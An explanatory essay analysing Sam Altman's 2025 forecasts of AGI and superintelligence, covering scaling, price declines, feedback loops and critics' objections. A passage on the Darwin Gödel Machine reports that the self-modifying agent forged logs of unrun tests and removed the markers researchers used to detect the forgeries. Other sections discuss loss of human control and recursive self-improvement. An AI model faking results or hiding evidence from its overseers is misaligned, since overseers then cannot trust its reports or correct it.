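# Sam Altman's 2025 forecasts of superintelligence

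## January and February 2025: "Reflections" and "Three Observations"

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT. During 2025 he published several forecasts about when artificial intelligence would match and then pass human ability, and what would follow. The main ones are two essays on his personal blog, "Three Observations" (9 February) and "The Gentle Singularity" (10 June), and a livestream on 28 October in which he and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set dated goals for automating AI research. Altman is well informed because he sees work that OpenAI has not released, but he also has a stake in the forecasts because he has to raise the money to pay for that work. TIME reported in January 2025 that the company was losing billions of dollars a year and did not expect a profit until 2029.

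OpenAI has historically defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". In "Three Observations", Altman calls the term weakly defined and describes AGI as a system that can "tackle increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields". This definition is easier to satisfy, since a system only has to match people, and only in many fields. The term also has financial consequences for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer. According to TIME, Microsoft loses access to OpenAI's models once the company reaches AGI, which an unpublished agreement reportedly defines as a system that can generate about $100 billion in profits for early investors. Altman therefore includes a footnote assuring readers that his use of the term changes nothing in the Microsoft deal.

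The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book made the word "superintelligence" popular, defined it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in nearly every field. OpenAI, as quoted by VentureBeat, describes it as AI "vastly smarter than humans". Neither definition includes a test, so people could argue for years over whether a forecast of superintelligence had come true.

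Altman had already written in "The Intelligence Age", an essay of September 2024, that superintelligence was possible in "a few thousand days (!)", though it might take longer. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*, calculated that 2,000 days is about five and a half years and 5,000 days just under fourteen. Counted from the essay's publication, that gives a range from early 2030 to mid-2038.

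### "Reflections" and the January hype

"Reflections", which Altman posted on 5 January 2025, is mostly a memoir of ChatGPT's first two years and of the days in November 2023 when OpenAI's board fired him and then took him back. Near the end, Altman wrote that OpenAI was now "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it" and was starting to aim past AGI at superintelligence. He also thought that in 2025 the first AI agents (systems that carry out a task over many steps, with limited human direction) might "join the workforce" and materially change what companies produce.

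In the sentence about AGI, Altman claimed only that OpenAI knew how to build it, and he gave no date. In a Bloomberg interview quoted by TIME, he said AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's term, which ends in January 2029. In December 2024 he had guessed that the world would go on in mostly the same way after AGI, with "a long continuation" before superintelligence. Together, these statements put AGI before 2029 and superintelligence some way into the 2030s, or a little earlier.

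"Reflections" offers little support for its claim that OpenAI knows how to build AGI, beyond the remark that models can now do complex reasoning. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the industry, disputed that AGI was close to a solved problem. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told interviewers that it was too uncertain whether today's hardware would suffice for anyone to make categorical declarations. VentureBeat (2025) quoted the publicist and AI critic Ed Zitron, who wanted journalists to stop printing Altman's statements as though they were true.

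Two weeks later, on 20 January, Altman posted that OpenAI had not built AGI and would not deploy it the next month, and told followers to cut their expectations "100x". He was responding to rumours on the social network X that OpenAI had secretly achieved AGI. *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl* (Nolan, 2025) traced the rumours to teasing posts by OpenAI employees and to a theory from the writer Gwern Branwen. Branwen suggested that the company's new reasoning models could produce training data for their successors, and that OpenAI might therefore have reached the threshold of recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems speeds up the development of the next. Fortune (2025) pointed out that Altman had fed the excitement with a post less than three weeks before this denial.

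A more telling correction came from Noam Brown, a leading OpenAI researcher, who wrote that same week that "plenty of unsolved research problems remain". This is hard to square with knowing how to build AGI, unless "know how" means having a direction that looks promising. (Nolan's article also places "a few thousand days" in the January post. The phrase belongs to the September essay, and "Reflections" contains no date for superintelligence.)

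### Intelligence as the logarithm of resources

"Three Observations" appeared on 9 February, the day of the Super Bowl, when OpenAI also ran its first television commercial. It makes three claims about the economics of AI and then describes the society Altman expects if they hold. In *Observations About Sam Altman's Observations*, the technology writer M.G. Siegler called the post "a bit all over the place" and could not tell whether he was reading Altman's private notes or a company statement. It reads more like a company statement, since Altman opens with "our mission", writes "we" throughout and thanks three colleagues for reviewing drafts. Siegler also noticed that "The Intelligence Age" had mentioned only superintelligence and never AGI, whereas the new post focused on AGI again. Altman does not explain the change.

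The first observation is that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". Altman says these resources are chiefly training compute, data, and inference compute, which is the computing power a model uses when someone runs it. The base-10 logarithm of a number is the power of ten that produces it, so the logarithm of 10 is 1, of 100 is 2 and of 1,000 is 3. On this scale, each one-point gain in intelligence takes ten times as many extra resources as the one before. Going from 1 to 2 takes 90 extra units, and going from 2 to 3 takes 900.

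Altman bases the claim on scaling laws, measured regularities that predict how a model improves as computing power and data grow. He says that they are accurate over many orders of magnitude and that one can apparently spend "arbitrary amounts of money" and keep getting predictable gains. But the best-known scaling laws predict a model's error in guessing the next piece of text. Altman's claim adds the assumption that lower error means higher intelligence, and he gives no unit for intelligence.

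Later data roughly fit a logarithmic relationship, in which capabilities rise steadily as spending multiplies. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, combines benchmark results into a single capabilities index. The top score has risen in a straight line since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason at length. OpenAI's spending on compute has grown about threefold a year over a similar period, according to Josh You's November 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The match is loose because some of that spending goes on serving customers, algorithms also improved, and the people who built the index chose its scale.

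### The falling price

Altman's second observation is that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, and that lower prices lead to much more use. He compares the fall in cost with Moore's law, the long-standing trend in computer chips, which he gives as a doubling every 18 months. That works out to about 1.6-fold a year.

His example is the price per token (a word or piece of a word), which he says dropped about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. Over roughly 15 months, that is about 55-fold a year, far above the tenfold it is meant to illustrate. The figure also does not match OpenAI's list prices. GPT-4 launched in March 2023 at $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens. GPT-4o launched in May 2024 at $5 and $15, a sixfold drop for input and fourfold for output. Altman probably had in mind GPT-4o mini, a smaller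 model that OpenAI released in July 2024 at 15 cents and 60 cents. Those prices are 200 and 100 times lower than GPT-4's, and 150 is halfway between.

The slip matters a little because the claim is about a *given level* of AI, and a small model is a fair comparison only if it performs as well as the old large one. EconoTimes' *Epoch AI Data Show a 99.5% Drop in Prices* gives prices for a fixed level of performance, a score of 86 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Listed prices for models at that level fell about 99.5 percent between March 2023 and February 2025. A 200-fold fall in 23 months is about 16-fold a year, so the general claim holds up better than the example.

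Other estimates vary widely with the benchmark and the method. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that prices fall five- to tenfold each year, and the estimates in the earlier studies it reviews range from about threefold on one mathematics test to a thousandfold at some performance levels. In the most recent large estimate, from Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill at successive dates. Their paper, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the price fell about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In their most striking case, the price of scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science fell from 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3 in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months.

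So Altman's estimate of a tenfold yearly fall in price was, if anything, slightly low. But he did not mention that the fall slows over time. The price of a given level of performance falls about 75-fold a year when that level is new, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new capability until competitors catch up. They also warn that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. One of their readers, Nils H. Lehr, added that investors cover the losses of AI companies, so part of the fall may be subsidy. Altman himself had written in January 2025 that OpenAI was losing money on its $200-a-month subscription.

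Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, accepted the price trend and expected it to continue for a while even if capabilities mostly stalled. He was less impressed by the logarithmic relationship, arguing that even if it is entirely correct, it shows less than it seems to.

### The case for ever larger investment

Altman's third observation gives a reason to keep investing even though intelligence grows only with the logarithm of the resources used. If each further step costs ten times the last, investors will eventually reach one that is not worth its price, unless the value of each step also rises fast enough. Altman writes that the socioeconomic value of "linearly increasing intelligence" is "super-exponential in nature", and concludes that he sees "no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future".

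Whether the conclusion follows depends on how fast value grows compared with cost. The table compares two assumptions about value for resources R of 10, 100 and 1,000, which give intelligence I of 1, 2 and 3. Value is in the same units as resources.

| Resources R | Intelligence I | Value if 10^(I/2) | Value per unit of R | Value if 10^(I²/2) | Value per unit of R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 3.2 | 0.32 | 3.2 | 0.32 |
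| 100 | 2 | 10 | 0.10 | 100 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 32 | 0.03 | 31,623 | 32 |

If value is 10^(I/2), each step in intelligence multiplies value by about 3.2. This growth is exponential, but the investment is still bad because each step multiplies the cost by ten. Raising R from 100 to 1,000 costs 900 and adds about 22 in value. If value is 10^(I²/2), growth is super-exponential. The same 900 adds more than 31,000, and the next step has an even higher return. Both cases use the same logarithm and differ only in the assumption about value.

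Even super-exponential growth in value does not quite support Altman's conclusion about the near future. If value were 10^(I²/20), for example, it would grow super-exponentially and eventually overtake cost, but value per unit of resources would keep falling until R reached ten billion. An investor also needs to know how sharply the curve bends and where the industry is on it now.

Altman offers data for the other two claims but none for this one, neither revenue figures nor a study of what better models are worth to their users. Mowshowitz left open whether the claim was true, partly because a "linear" increase in intelligence is hard to define. He thought the answer would differ by task. In many jobs, intelligence beyond what the work requires adds little, but in others, crossing a threshold brings very large returns. If he is right, no single curve describes AI as a whole, and the case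 for investment depends on how much of the economy consists of the second kind of work.

The socioeconomic value Altman describes is not the same as revenue for whoever paid for the computers. He compares AI to the transistor, a discovery that spread into almost everything and whose gains ended up "very widely distributed", and notes that people do not think much about transistor companies. That outcome would be good for the public but less so for shareholders, particularly if the price of a given capability drops tenfold in a year and the company has to earn back its outlay before then. Investors have kept paying anyway. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, a rival developer, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

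### The junior coworker and the world of 2035

Altman then turns from economics to agents, which he thinks will come to feel like virtual coworkers. As an example, he imagines a software engineering agent that could eventually do most of what an engineer with a few years' experience at a top company can do, on tasks lasting up to a couple of days. He says it will not have the biggest new ideas, will need "lots of human supervision and direction", and will be surprisingly bad at some things. This agent is close to the "research intern" that OpenAI set as a goal in October, though Altman gives no date here.

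Altman asks the reader to imagine 1,000 such coworkers, then a million, then the same in every field of knowledge work. He does not say who will supervise them. If one engineer can direct ten agents, a million agents need 100,000 engineers, so the need for supervision, which he concedes, limits how many agents can be used. To exceed that limit, agents would have to need less supervision or be supervised by other agents.

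Altman expects little to change in the short run, with people spending 2025 much as they spent 2024. By 2035, he says, perhaps everyone on earth will be able to accomplish more than the most impactful person can today, and anyone "should be able to marshall the intellectual capacity equivalent to everyone in 2025". He does not derive this, but it can be checked against his claim about prices. A tenfold fall every year for ten years is a factor of ten billion, and the world has about eight billion people. So if a person could buy AI equal to one human mind in 2025, the same money would buy the equivalent of all humanity in 2035. This calculation assumes that AI already equalled a person in 2025 and that prices keep falling at the same rate. At 4.7-fold a year, the rate that Roodman and Bye found for capabilities two years old, prices would fall by a factor of only about five million in ten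 years.

Mowshowitz objected to the forecast that everyone could accomplish more than today's most impactful person, arguing that there is not enough physical matter within reach for them all to do so. Altman partly acknowledges in the essay that intelligence is not the only thing in short supply. He expects the price of many goods to fall dramatically, but writes that luxury goods and a few scarce resources, such as land, may become much more expensive.

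### Labour, safety and individual power

In the most guarded part of the essay, Altman writes that the balance of power between capital and labour "could easily get messed up" and might need early intervention. He suggests a "compute budget" that would let everyone on earth use a lot of AI, and says that just driving the cost of intelligence as low as possible might also work. The second remedy looks doubtful given his own passage on scarcity. Cheap intelligence lowers the price of what knowledge workers sell as well as what they buy, and their rents may be rising meanwhile. OpenAI held at the time that developers could choose to build AI that complements workers instead of replacing them. Mowshowitz did not believe that choice would survive competition, since companies would build replacements wherever it was profitable.

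Altman promises not to be reckless about safety and expects "some major decisions and limitations related to AGI safety that will be unpopular", without naming any. He argues that the general direction should still be toward giving individuals more control over the technology, including by open-sourcing more of it. The other likely path he sees is authoritarian governments using AI for mass surveillance and control of their populations.

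Mowshowitz was angriest about what he saw as Altman hiding the main danger, that people might lose control of systems more capable than themselves. Altman described AGI as, in one sense, "just another tool". Mowshowitz replied that the tools were already turning into agents, and that agents smarter and faster than people would compete with them. He asked how humans would stay in charge once everyone commanded unlimited genius, and what would happen when people set their geniuses against each other. Altman also described the road ahead as "fairly clear", which seemed to suggest that the technical problems were solved. Mowshowitz called that suggestion false.

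The essay contains a partial reply. Altman says that OpenAI releases products early and often so that society and the technology have time to adapt to each other, and in "Reflections" he had called gradual release the best way to make an AI system safe. This is a reasonable argument about misuse and about mistakes people can notice and correct, but it does not address the case Mowshowitz had in mind, where the first serious mistake cannot be reversed. "Three Observations" does not list loss of human control among the dangers. Altman knew the argument well, having called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in a 2015 essay, which TIME quotes.

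## June 2025: "The Gentle Singularity"

Altman published "The Gentle Singularity" on 10 June 2025, four months after "Three Observations". The February post was about AGI, a term the June essay uses only once, in passing. Altman says OpenAI is above all "a superintelligence research company", and he opens the essay with a claim about the present: "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started."

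In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, usually because its value goes to infinity. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) explains that futurists apply the term to the rate of progress. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the word its usual meaning for AI in 1993. *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* (Riemer and Peter, 2026) summarises that meaning as the point at which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and begins improving itself, so fast that people can no longer predict or control the result.

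The mechanism behind this is recursive self-improvement. Harris, summarising a critique by the philosopher David Thorstad, describes an AI system that improves itself, which makes it better able to do so again, and may repeat the process many times. The mathematician I.J. Good made the argument in 1965, in a passage that Gary Marcus quotes in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every such activity could design better machines still. Such a machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

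*Past the event horizon?* (Kahn, 2025) defines "takeoff" as the moment when AI begins to improve itself. Researchers disagree about whether takeoff would be fast or slow. A common test for a slow takeoff is whether world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. The title of Altman's essay, "The Gentle Singularity," puts him in the slow camp, or the "slowish" one, as Kahn calls it.

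An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole from which nothing can return. Nick Bostrom, quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, pointed out that a person falling in would cross it while everything still seemed the same. The image suits Altman's view that the change is under way and "much less weird than it seems like it should be". It also makes his claim hard to test, since ordinary life counts as evidence for it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, noticed a similar problem. If the transformation starts while life seems normal, people can treat each new capability as another sign of it. Marcus rightly complained that Altman never defines the singularity. The closest Altman comes is "wonders become routine, and then table stakes", which describes how people get used to new products.

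In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Zvi Mowshowitz took little comfort from how normal the world still looked, arguing that it would not look strange until superintelligence was built. If the takeoff had started, he wrote, this was the "calm before the storm".

### The dated forecasts

Altman attaches dates to several forecasts, with varying degrees of confidence.

| Date | Forecast | Altman's wording |
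|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Agents that do "real cognitive work" | "has seen the arrival" |
| 2026 | Systems that can "figure out novel insights" | "will likely see" |
| 2027 | Robots that do tasks in the real world | "may see" |
| 2030 | One person gets much more done than in 2020 | "will be a striking change" |
| 2030s | Intelligence and energy become "wildly abundant" | "are going to" |
| By 2035 | Space colonisation begins, or high-bandwidth brain-computer interfaces arrive | "maybe" |

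Altman states some later forecasts more confidently than earlier ones. He says robots "may" arrive in 2027, but predicts abundant energy in the 2030s without hedging.

The forecasts for 2026 and 2027 depend heavily on what counts as a novel insight or a real-world task. Factory robots have done tasks in the real world for decades, so Altman must mean something more general, but he names no task. He had been more cautious about novel insights a week earlier, at a conference in San Francisco, where he gave two limits that he left out of the essay. According to BigDATAwire's *AI Agents To Drive Scientific Discovery Within a Year, Altman Predicts* (2025), he bet that agents would start helping people discover new knowledge in 2026 "in some limited cases, at least in some small ways".

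Altman also writes that the 2030s "may not be wildly different" in the most important ways, because people will still love their families, play games and swim in lakes. Mowshowitz replied that people in 1000 BCE did all those things too, so the forecast amounts to saying that people will be alive. In his next paragraph, Altman says the decade will likely be wildly different from any before it.

### AI that speeds up AI research

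Altman expects progress to accelerate because of three feedback loops. In the one he considers most significant, researchers use AI to build better AI, which then helps them more. He grants that this differs from a system rewriting its own code without people, but calls it "a larval version of recursive self-improvement".

As evidence, Altman says that scientists report being "two or three times more productive" than before AI. The economist Robin Hanson asked why, then, their wages had not doubled or tripled. Mowshowitz answered that pay changes slowly and depends on what workers can bargain for, so it can lag behind a technical advance by years. That explains the wages, but other estimates of the gain are much lower than the one Altman cites. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* estimates that AI makes researchers at leading AI companies perhaps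 3 to 30 percent more productive. It also cites a paper finding that scientists who used AI produced about 30 percent more papers in 2024 than similar scientists who did not.

Altman then imagines doing "a decade's worth of research in a year, or a month", which would be 10 or 120 times the historical pace. At those rates, all the discoveries of the twentieth century, from quantum physics to the internet, would have taken ten years or ten months.

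Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research institute in Oxford, has tried to estimate how far such a loop could go. According to 80,000 Hours, he thought it would most likely compress three years of AI progress into one, and possibly as many as ten. Altman's lower figure is at the top of that range. More efficient algorithms have more than tripled the number of AI models that a given set of chips can run each year. At that rate, even three years' progress would turn 10 million digital workers into about 270 million.

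Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, thought new research supported Altman. A few weeks before the essay, the AI researcher Jeff Clune and a team from the Tokyo startup Sakana AI had published the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own program. The agent takes a coding test, reads the logs of its performance, makes one change to its own code and takes the test again. Versions that still work go into an archive, even if they score worse than their parents, and the agent can start its next attempt from any of them. This helps it avoid getting stuck on an unproductive line of changes.

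After 80 generations, the agent's score on SWE-bench, a common coding benchmark, had risen from 20 to 50 percent. On another benchmark, Polyglot, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent, while the best agent designed by people scored 16 percent. The improvements carried over when the researchers switched the underlying AI model.

The researchers could swap the language model because the agent had rewritten only the software around it, which shows how limited the self-improvement was. Riemer and Peter write that, in current systems generally, AI helps write the surrounding software and produce training data, but a model does not edit its own weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. The experiment is good evidence that an agent can improve part of itself over many rounds, given a test to score the results, but weak evidence of a takeoff, which would require improvements to make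 further improvements come faster.

The agent also sometimes forged logs of tests it had never run. When the researchers rewarded it for doing this less, it sometimes removed the markers they used to detect the forgeries. Kahn concluded that Altman might be right about the event horizon, but that it was still unclear whether the singularity would be gentle.

### Revenue, robots and the price of electricity

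In the second loop, revenue from AI pays for more chips and data centres, which run better AI that earns more revenue. 80,000 Hours considers the evidence for this loop stronger than the evidence for the research loop. Leading AI companies have been increasing their computing power three- to fourfold a year and their revenue four- to fivefold. But investors have funded much of the expansion, so the loop is not yet self-sustaining.

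The third loop is physical. Altman supposes that people build the first million humanoid robots "the old-fashioned way", and that those robots then dig up minerals, drive trucks and run factories to build more robots, chip plants and data centres. Building a million may be the easy part, since car factories already make about 90 million cars a year. The robots would also have to be good enough to do all those jobs, and Altman says only that robots able to build other robots "aren't that far off".

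If robots were good enough, their economic effect could be very large. Today a company can reinvest its profits in machines but cannot manufacture more workers, and a second factory is of little use without people to staff it. With robots, the company could build both the factory and its workforce. 80,000 Hours reports a calculation by Epoch AI that general-purpose robots costing under $10,000 each would make the economy grow by 30 percent a year.

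Altman also expects the cost of intelligence to "converge to near the cost of electricity" as machines take over the building of data centres. Running AI requires power, as well as chips and buildings, whose cost the owner spreads over their working life. Automation would remove most of the labour cost of the chips and buildings, leaving mainly the power bill.

80,000 Hours uses a figure of about $2 an hour for running an AI chip. If the chip and its cooling draw one kilowatt, and power costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity makes up a twentieth of that. Bringing the cost of AI down to the cost of its electricity would therefore cut it roughly twentyfold, but only once. At the tenfold yearly fall that Altman described in February, prices would drop that far in about 16 months. Further savings would have to come from cheaper power or from chips and algorithms that do more with it.

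Altman says an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 watt-hours, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 0.3. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar would buy enough electricity for about 29,000 queries. This makes his claim that "intelligence too cheap to meter is well within grasp" plausible for short questions. The claim is less plausible for agents that work for days, and buyers would pay low prices only if competition forced sellers to charge close to cost.

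### "One smooth curve"

Altman expects living through these changes to feel "impressive but manageable". He writes that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", but is "one smooth curve". He asks readers to compare how having something close to AGI by 2025 would have sounded in 2020 with how those five years actually went.

This is a fair description of a steady exponential. Something that doubles every year will be 1,024 times its current size in ten years and was 1/1,024 of its current size ten years ago. These ratios are the same in every year, so no point on the curve is special.

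But Altman has just described feedback loops that could shorten each doubling. The table compares steady yearly doublings with doublings that each take half as long as the one before.

| Doublings completed | Level | Years elapsed, steady | Years elapsed, shortening | Length of latest shortening doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 year |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1.5 | 6 months |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 1.75 | 3 months |
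| 4 | 16 | 4 | 1.875 | 6.5 weeks |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10 | 1.998 | 17 hours |

All the doublings fit within two years, however many there are, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never adds up to more than 2. The curve 2/(2 − t), where t is the time in years, passes through these points and goes to infinity as t approaches 2. This is a singularity in the mathematical sense, yet the curve is smooth at every moment before it, so smoothness does not make a change manageable. The experience of 2020 to 2025 doesn't settle much either, since the two processes look alike early on and both reach level 2 after a year.

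Papworth quotes an early version of this argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became prominent for warning about AI. Yudkowsky supposed that computing speed doubles with every two years of researchers' work. Once the researchers are AIs running on those computers, two years of their work takes one calendar year, then six months, then three.

Altman could answer that real processes run into bottlenecks long before they reach infinity. For the research loop, 80,000 Hours says much depends on whether doubling the research effort, with the number of chips fixed, at least doubles the quality of the algorithms. If quality more than doubles, each round comes sooner than the last, but if it less than doubles, the rounds get longer and the loop fades. Estimates from past research are consistent with either result, though 80,000 Hours thinks there is a good chance that the loop would speed up.

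In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky himself guessed that giving Intel's engineers far more advanced computers would barely speed up Moore's law, perhaps to a doubling every 17 months instead of 18, because computing power was not their bottleneck. This example supports Altman as long as AI is a tool used by human researchers, but supports him less once AI does their work.

Altman's February essay suggests another answer. If intelligence grows with the logarithm of resources, doubling resources at regular intervals would raise it linearly. Computer chess fits this pattern. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy published a graph showing that chess programs' ratings rose almost linearly for more than 30 years, while computing capacity and algorithms improved exponentially. But if the intervals between doublings shorten, intelligence would rise faster and faster, with equal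 gains arriving, for example, after a year, then six months, then three.

Altman relies mainly on people's ability to adapt "to almost anything". He concedes that whole classes of jobs will go away, but expects people to find new things to do, as they did after the industrial revolution. In December 2025, according to Fortune, he said on television that jobs might change over "pretty fast" but that he had no doubt people would find new ones.

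Mowshowitz objected that people cannot adapt to something that kills them, or compete with something sufficiently more capable. He also doubted Altman's idea of a slow "merge" between people and machines. In chess, a human and a computer working together could beat a computer alone until the human no longer added anything. The industrial revolution is a poor guide if AI can do the new jobs as well as the old ones.

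Rapid progress is a problem even if people keep control of AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), argue that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. Governments would face a rapid succession of hard-to-reverse decisions about issues such as new weapons of mass destruction and autocracies that use AI to hold power. Treaties can take years to negotiate, even if people get used to new products within weeks.

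A slow takeoff might not feel gentle either. 80,000 Hours describes GATE, an economic model from Epoch AI that starts when AI can do a tenth of economically important tasks. With its default assumptions, the economy doubles within five years and is 30 times larger after 15. By then it is growing 50 percent a year, doubling about every 20 months. This still counts as slow under the test based on world output. In an early 2026 interview reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns "the world is not prepared"*, Altman said he expected "a faster takeoff than I originally thought" and called this stressful.

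### Solve alignment, then share superintelligence

Near the end, Altman proposes a two-step plan. The first step is to solve the alignment problem, which he defines as guaranteeing that AI systems act towards "what we collectively really want over the long-term". His example of failure is the social media feed, which is very good at keeping people scrolling but works against their long-term preferences. The second step is to make superintelligence cheap and widely available, so that no person, company or country holds too much of it. Society would set broad bounds, and users would have a lot of freedom within them.

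Mowshowitz pointed out that the first step names a goal but no method. He also thought the steps conflicted, since an AI system that acts on what everyone collectively wants cannot give each user a lot of freedom unless somebody decides which takes priority. Altman says the sooner the world starts discussing the bounds on that freedom the better, but he proposes none. Mowshowitz also asked how spreading power beyond any one country fits with talk of America having to win an AI race.

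Eli Lifland, an AI forecaster, objected to the social media example. He worried that developers would be unable to align superintelligence with any goal at all, and thought the example gave the wrong impression of the problem. Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI safety, replied that Altman had the right target even if he was "wildly optimistic" about reaching it. Lifland's point about the example is a good one. As Mowshowitz observed, a feed already serves the company that runs it, and engineers know how to make it serve users better. The obstacle is the company's incentives, whereas nobody may know how to align superintelligence.

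The order of the steps, alignment before distribution, is also a problem. Altman writes that hundreds of millions of people rely on ChatGPT every day, and that even a small misalignment could do great harm at that scale. Distribution is therefore already well under way while alignment remains unsolved. He does not say how capable a system must be before a company should hold it back until alignment is solved.

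Altman wrote that a much richer world could consider new policies, and the commentator Matt Yglesias asked which ones he had in mind. Mowshowitz partly defended Altman on this point, arguing that anyone who names a painful trade-off before it becomes unavoidable invites attack, and that a rich society still in control of its future could work out the details later.

### Reassurance or hype

James Pethokoukis, who writes a pro-growth newsletter, read the essay more sympathetically. In *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, he called it a serious piece meant to persuade as well as inform. He saw it as an answer to Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, who had warned of 20 percent unemployment, and to a Pew survey in which only 17 percent of Americans viewed AI positively. Pethokoukis was inclined to believe in a gentle transition because important technologies have usually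 been slow to raise productivity.

If AI spreads as slowly as earlier technologies did, the change may be gentle, but abundance is unlikely to arrive in the early 2030s, when Altman expected it. Pethokoukis also doubted the timeline. He found no sign of it in economic data, business adoption or financial markets, only in chief executives' statements and the amount of money flowing in.

Gary Marcus was much harsher. Hours after the essay appeared, he asked whether Elizabeth Holmes had also kept "doubling down on bigger and bigger promises", and posted a picture of Altman's head on her portrait. Holmes founded Theranos, a blood-testing company that collapsed after investigators found it had deceived investors. According to Wilkins in *Sam Altman Goes Off at AI Skeptic*, Altman answered that he could not tell whether Marcus was a troll or "extremely intellectually dishonest", and that OpenAI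 had hundreds of millions of happy users. Those users are evidence that ChatGPT is useful, but not that superintelligence is close. Marcus replied that he would praise OpenAI's success if Altman had not helped overstate what the technology could do "today and in the near future".

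## October 2025: dated goals for automating AI research

In June, Altman had called AI that speeds up AI research the most significant of the feedback loops he identified, but he gave no date for a system that could do the research by itself. OpenAI set a date on 28 October. In the five weeks before that, Altman published a plan for far more computing power and answered two interviewers who pressed him about timing.

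The plan appeared on 23 September in a short blog post, "Abundant Intelligence". Altman wrote that OpenAI wanted "a factory that can produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week". A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor, so a year's production would need the power of about 52 reactors. Altman conceded that reaching this rate would take years and require new ideas in everything from chips to robotics. He argued that with ten gigawatts, AI might work out how to cure cancer or might tutor every student on earth, and that a world short of compute would have to choose between them. He gave no calculation linking either result to ten gigawatts. Near the end he added a commercial reason, that more compute is "the literal key to increasing revenue".

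### "By the end of this decade"

That same week, Altman was in Berlin to collect the Axel Springer Award. According to TechSpot's *Sam Altman predicts Artificial General Intelligence by 2030*, Jan Philipp Burgard, editor-in-chief of Die Welt, interviewed him there for a network of Axel Springer publications. Politico Magazine, one of these publications, printed the fullest version of his answer about superintelligence in *When Sam Altman Predicts a ‘Superintelligence’ Might Arrive* (2025). Altman said he would be "very surprised" if by 2030 there were no models "that are extraordinarily capable and do things that we ourselves cannot do".

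Fortune reported this on 26 September as Altman's boldest prediction yet of when AI would surpass human intelligence, and TechSpot's headline presented it as a forecast of AGI. Fortune ran the story again in June 2026 as *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), so the quotation can look newer than it is. Altman's statement is also a weaker claim than the headlines, since a chess program already does something no person can.

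Elsewhere in the interview, Altman gave a more useful test and an earlier date. He said that in "another couple of years" AI might plausibly make scientific discoveries that humans cannot make on their own, and that this would start to feel like something one could "properly call superintelligence". That points to about 2027, much sooner than the "few thousand days" he had suggested about a year earlier. But this test is much easier to meet than Bostrom's, which required superiority in nearly every field, so the looser definition may explain some of the apparent acceleration.

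On 17 October the economist Tyler Cowen interviewed Altman on stage for *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), an episode of Conversations with Tyler. Altman called GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest main model, the first to show "a glimmer of AI doing new science", and thought there was a chance that GPT-6 could "really do it". Cowen asked when AIs would run 85 percent of a significant division of OpenAI, and Altman answered "some small single-digit number of years". He expected an AI to run the whole company eventually, but thought people might take much longer to trust an AI chief executive than AI would take to get good at making the decisions.

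### A five-hour time horizon

In a livestream on 28 October (OpenAI, 2025), Pachocki said it was possible that deep learning, the method behind today's models, was "less than a decade away" from superintelligence, by which he meant systems "smarter than all of us on a large number of critical axes". He committed himself to very little by calling this only possible. His timeline would put superintelligence before late 2035, within the range that Altman's "few thousand days" covers.

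Pachocki used the models' time horizon to show how far they had progressed. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, had introduced a formal version of this measure in March. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) defined it as the time people typically take on tasks that a model completes 50 percent of the time. They timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software and AI research, and gave the same tasks to models. Models succeed less often on longer tasks, and the horizon is the task length at which a curve fitted to the results crosses 50 percent. It measures task difficulty rather than the model's speed, so a model with a five-hour horizon may finish a five-hour task in minutes. In March, the best models had horizons of around 50 minutes, and the figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024.

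Pachocki put the current generation of models at about five hours. He cited models matching the best contestants at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. His number presumably comes from the five hours contestants get for each day's problems.

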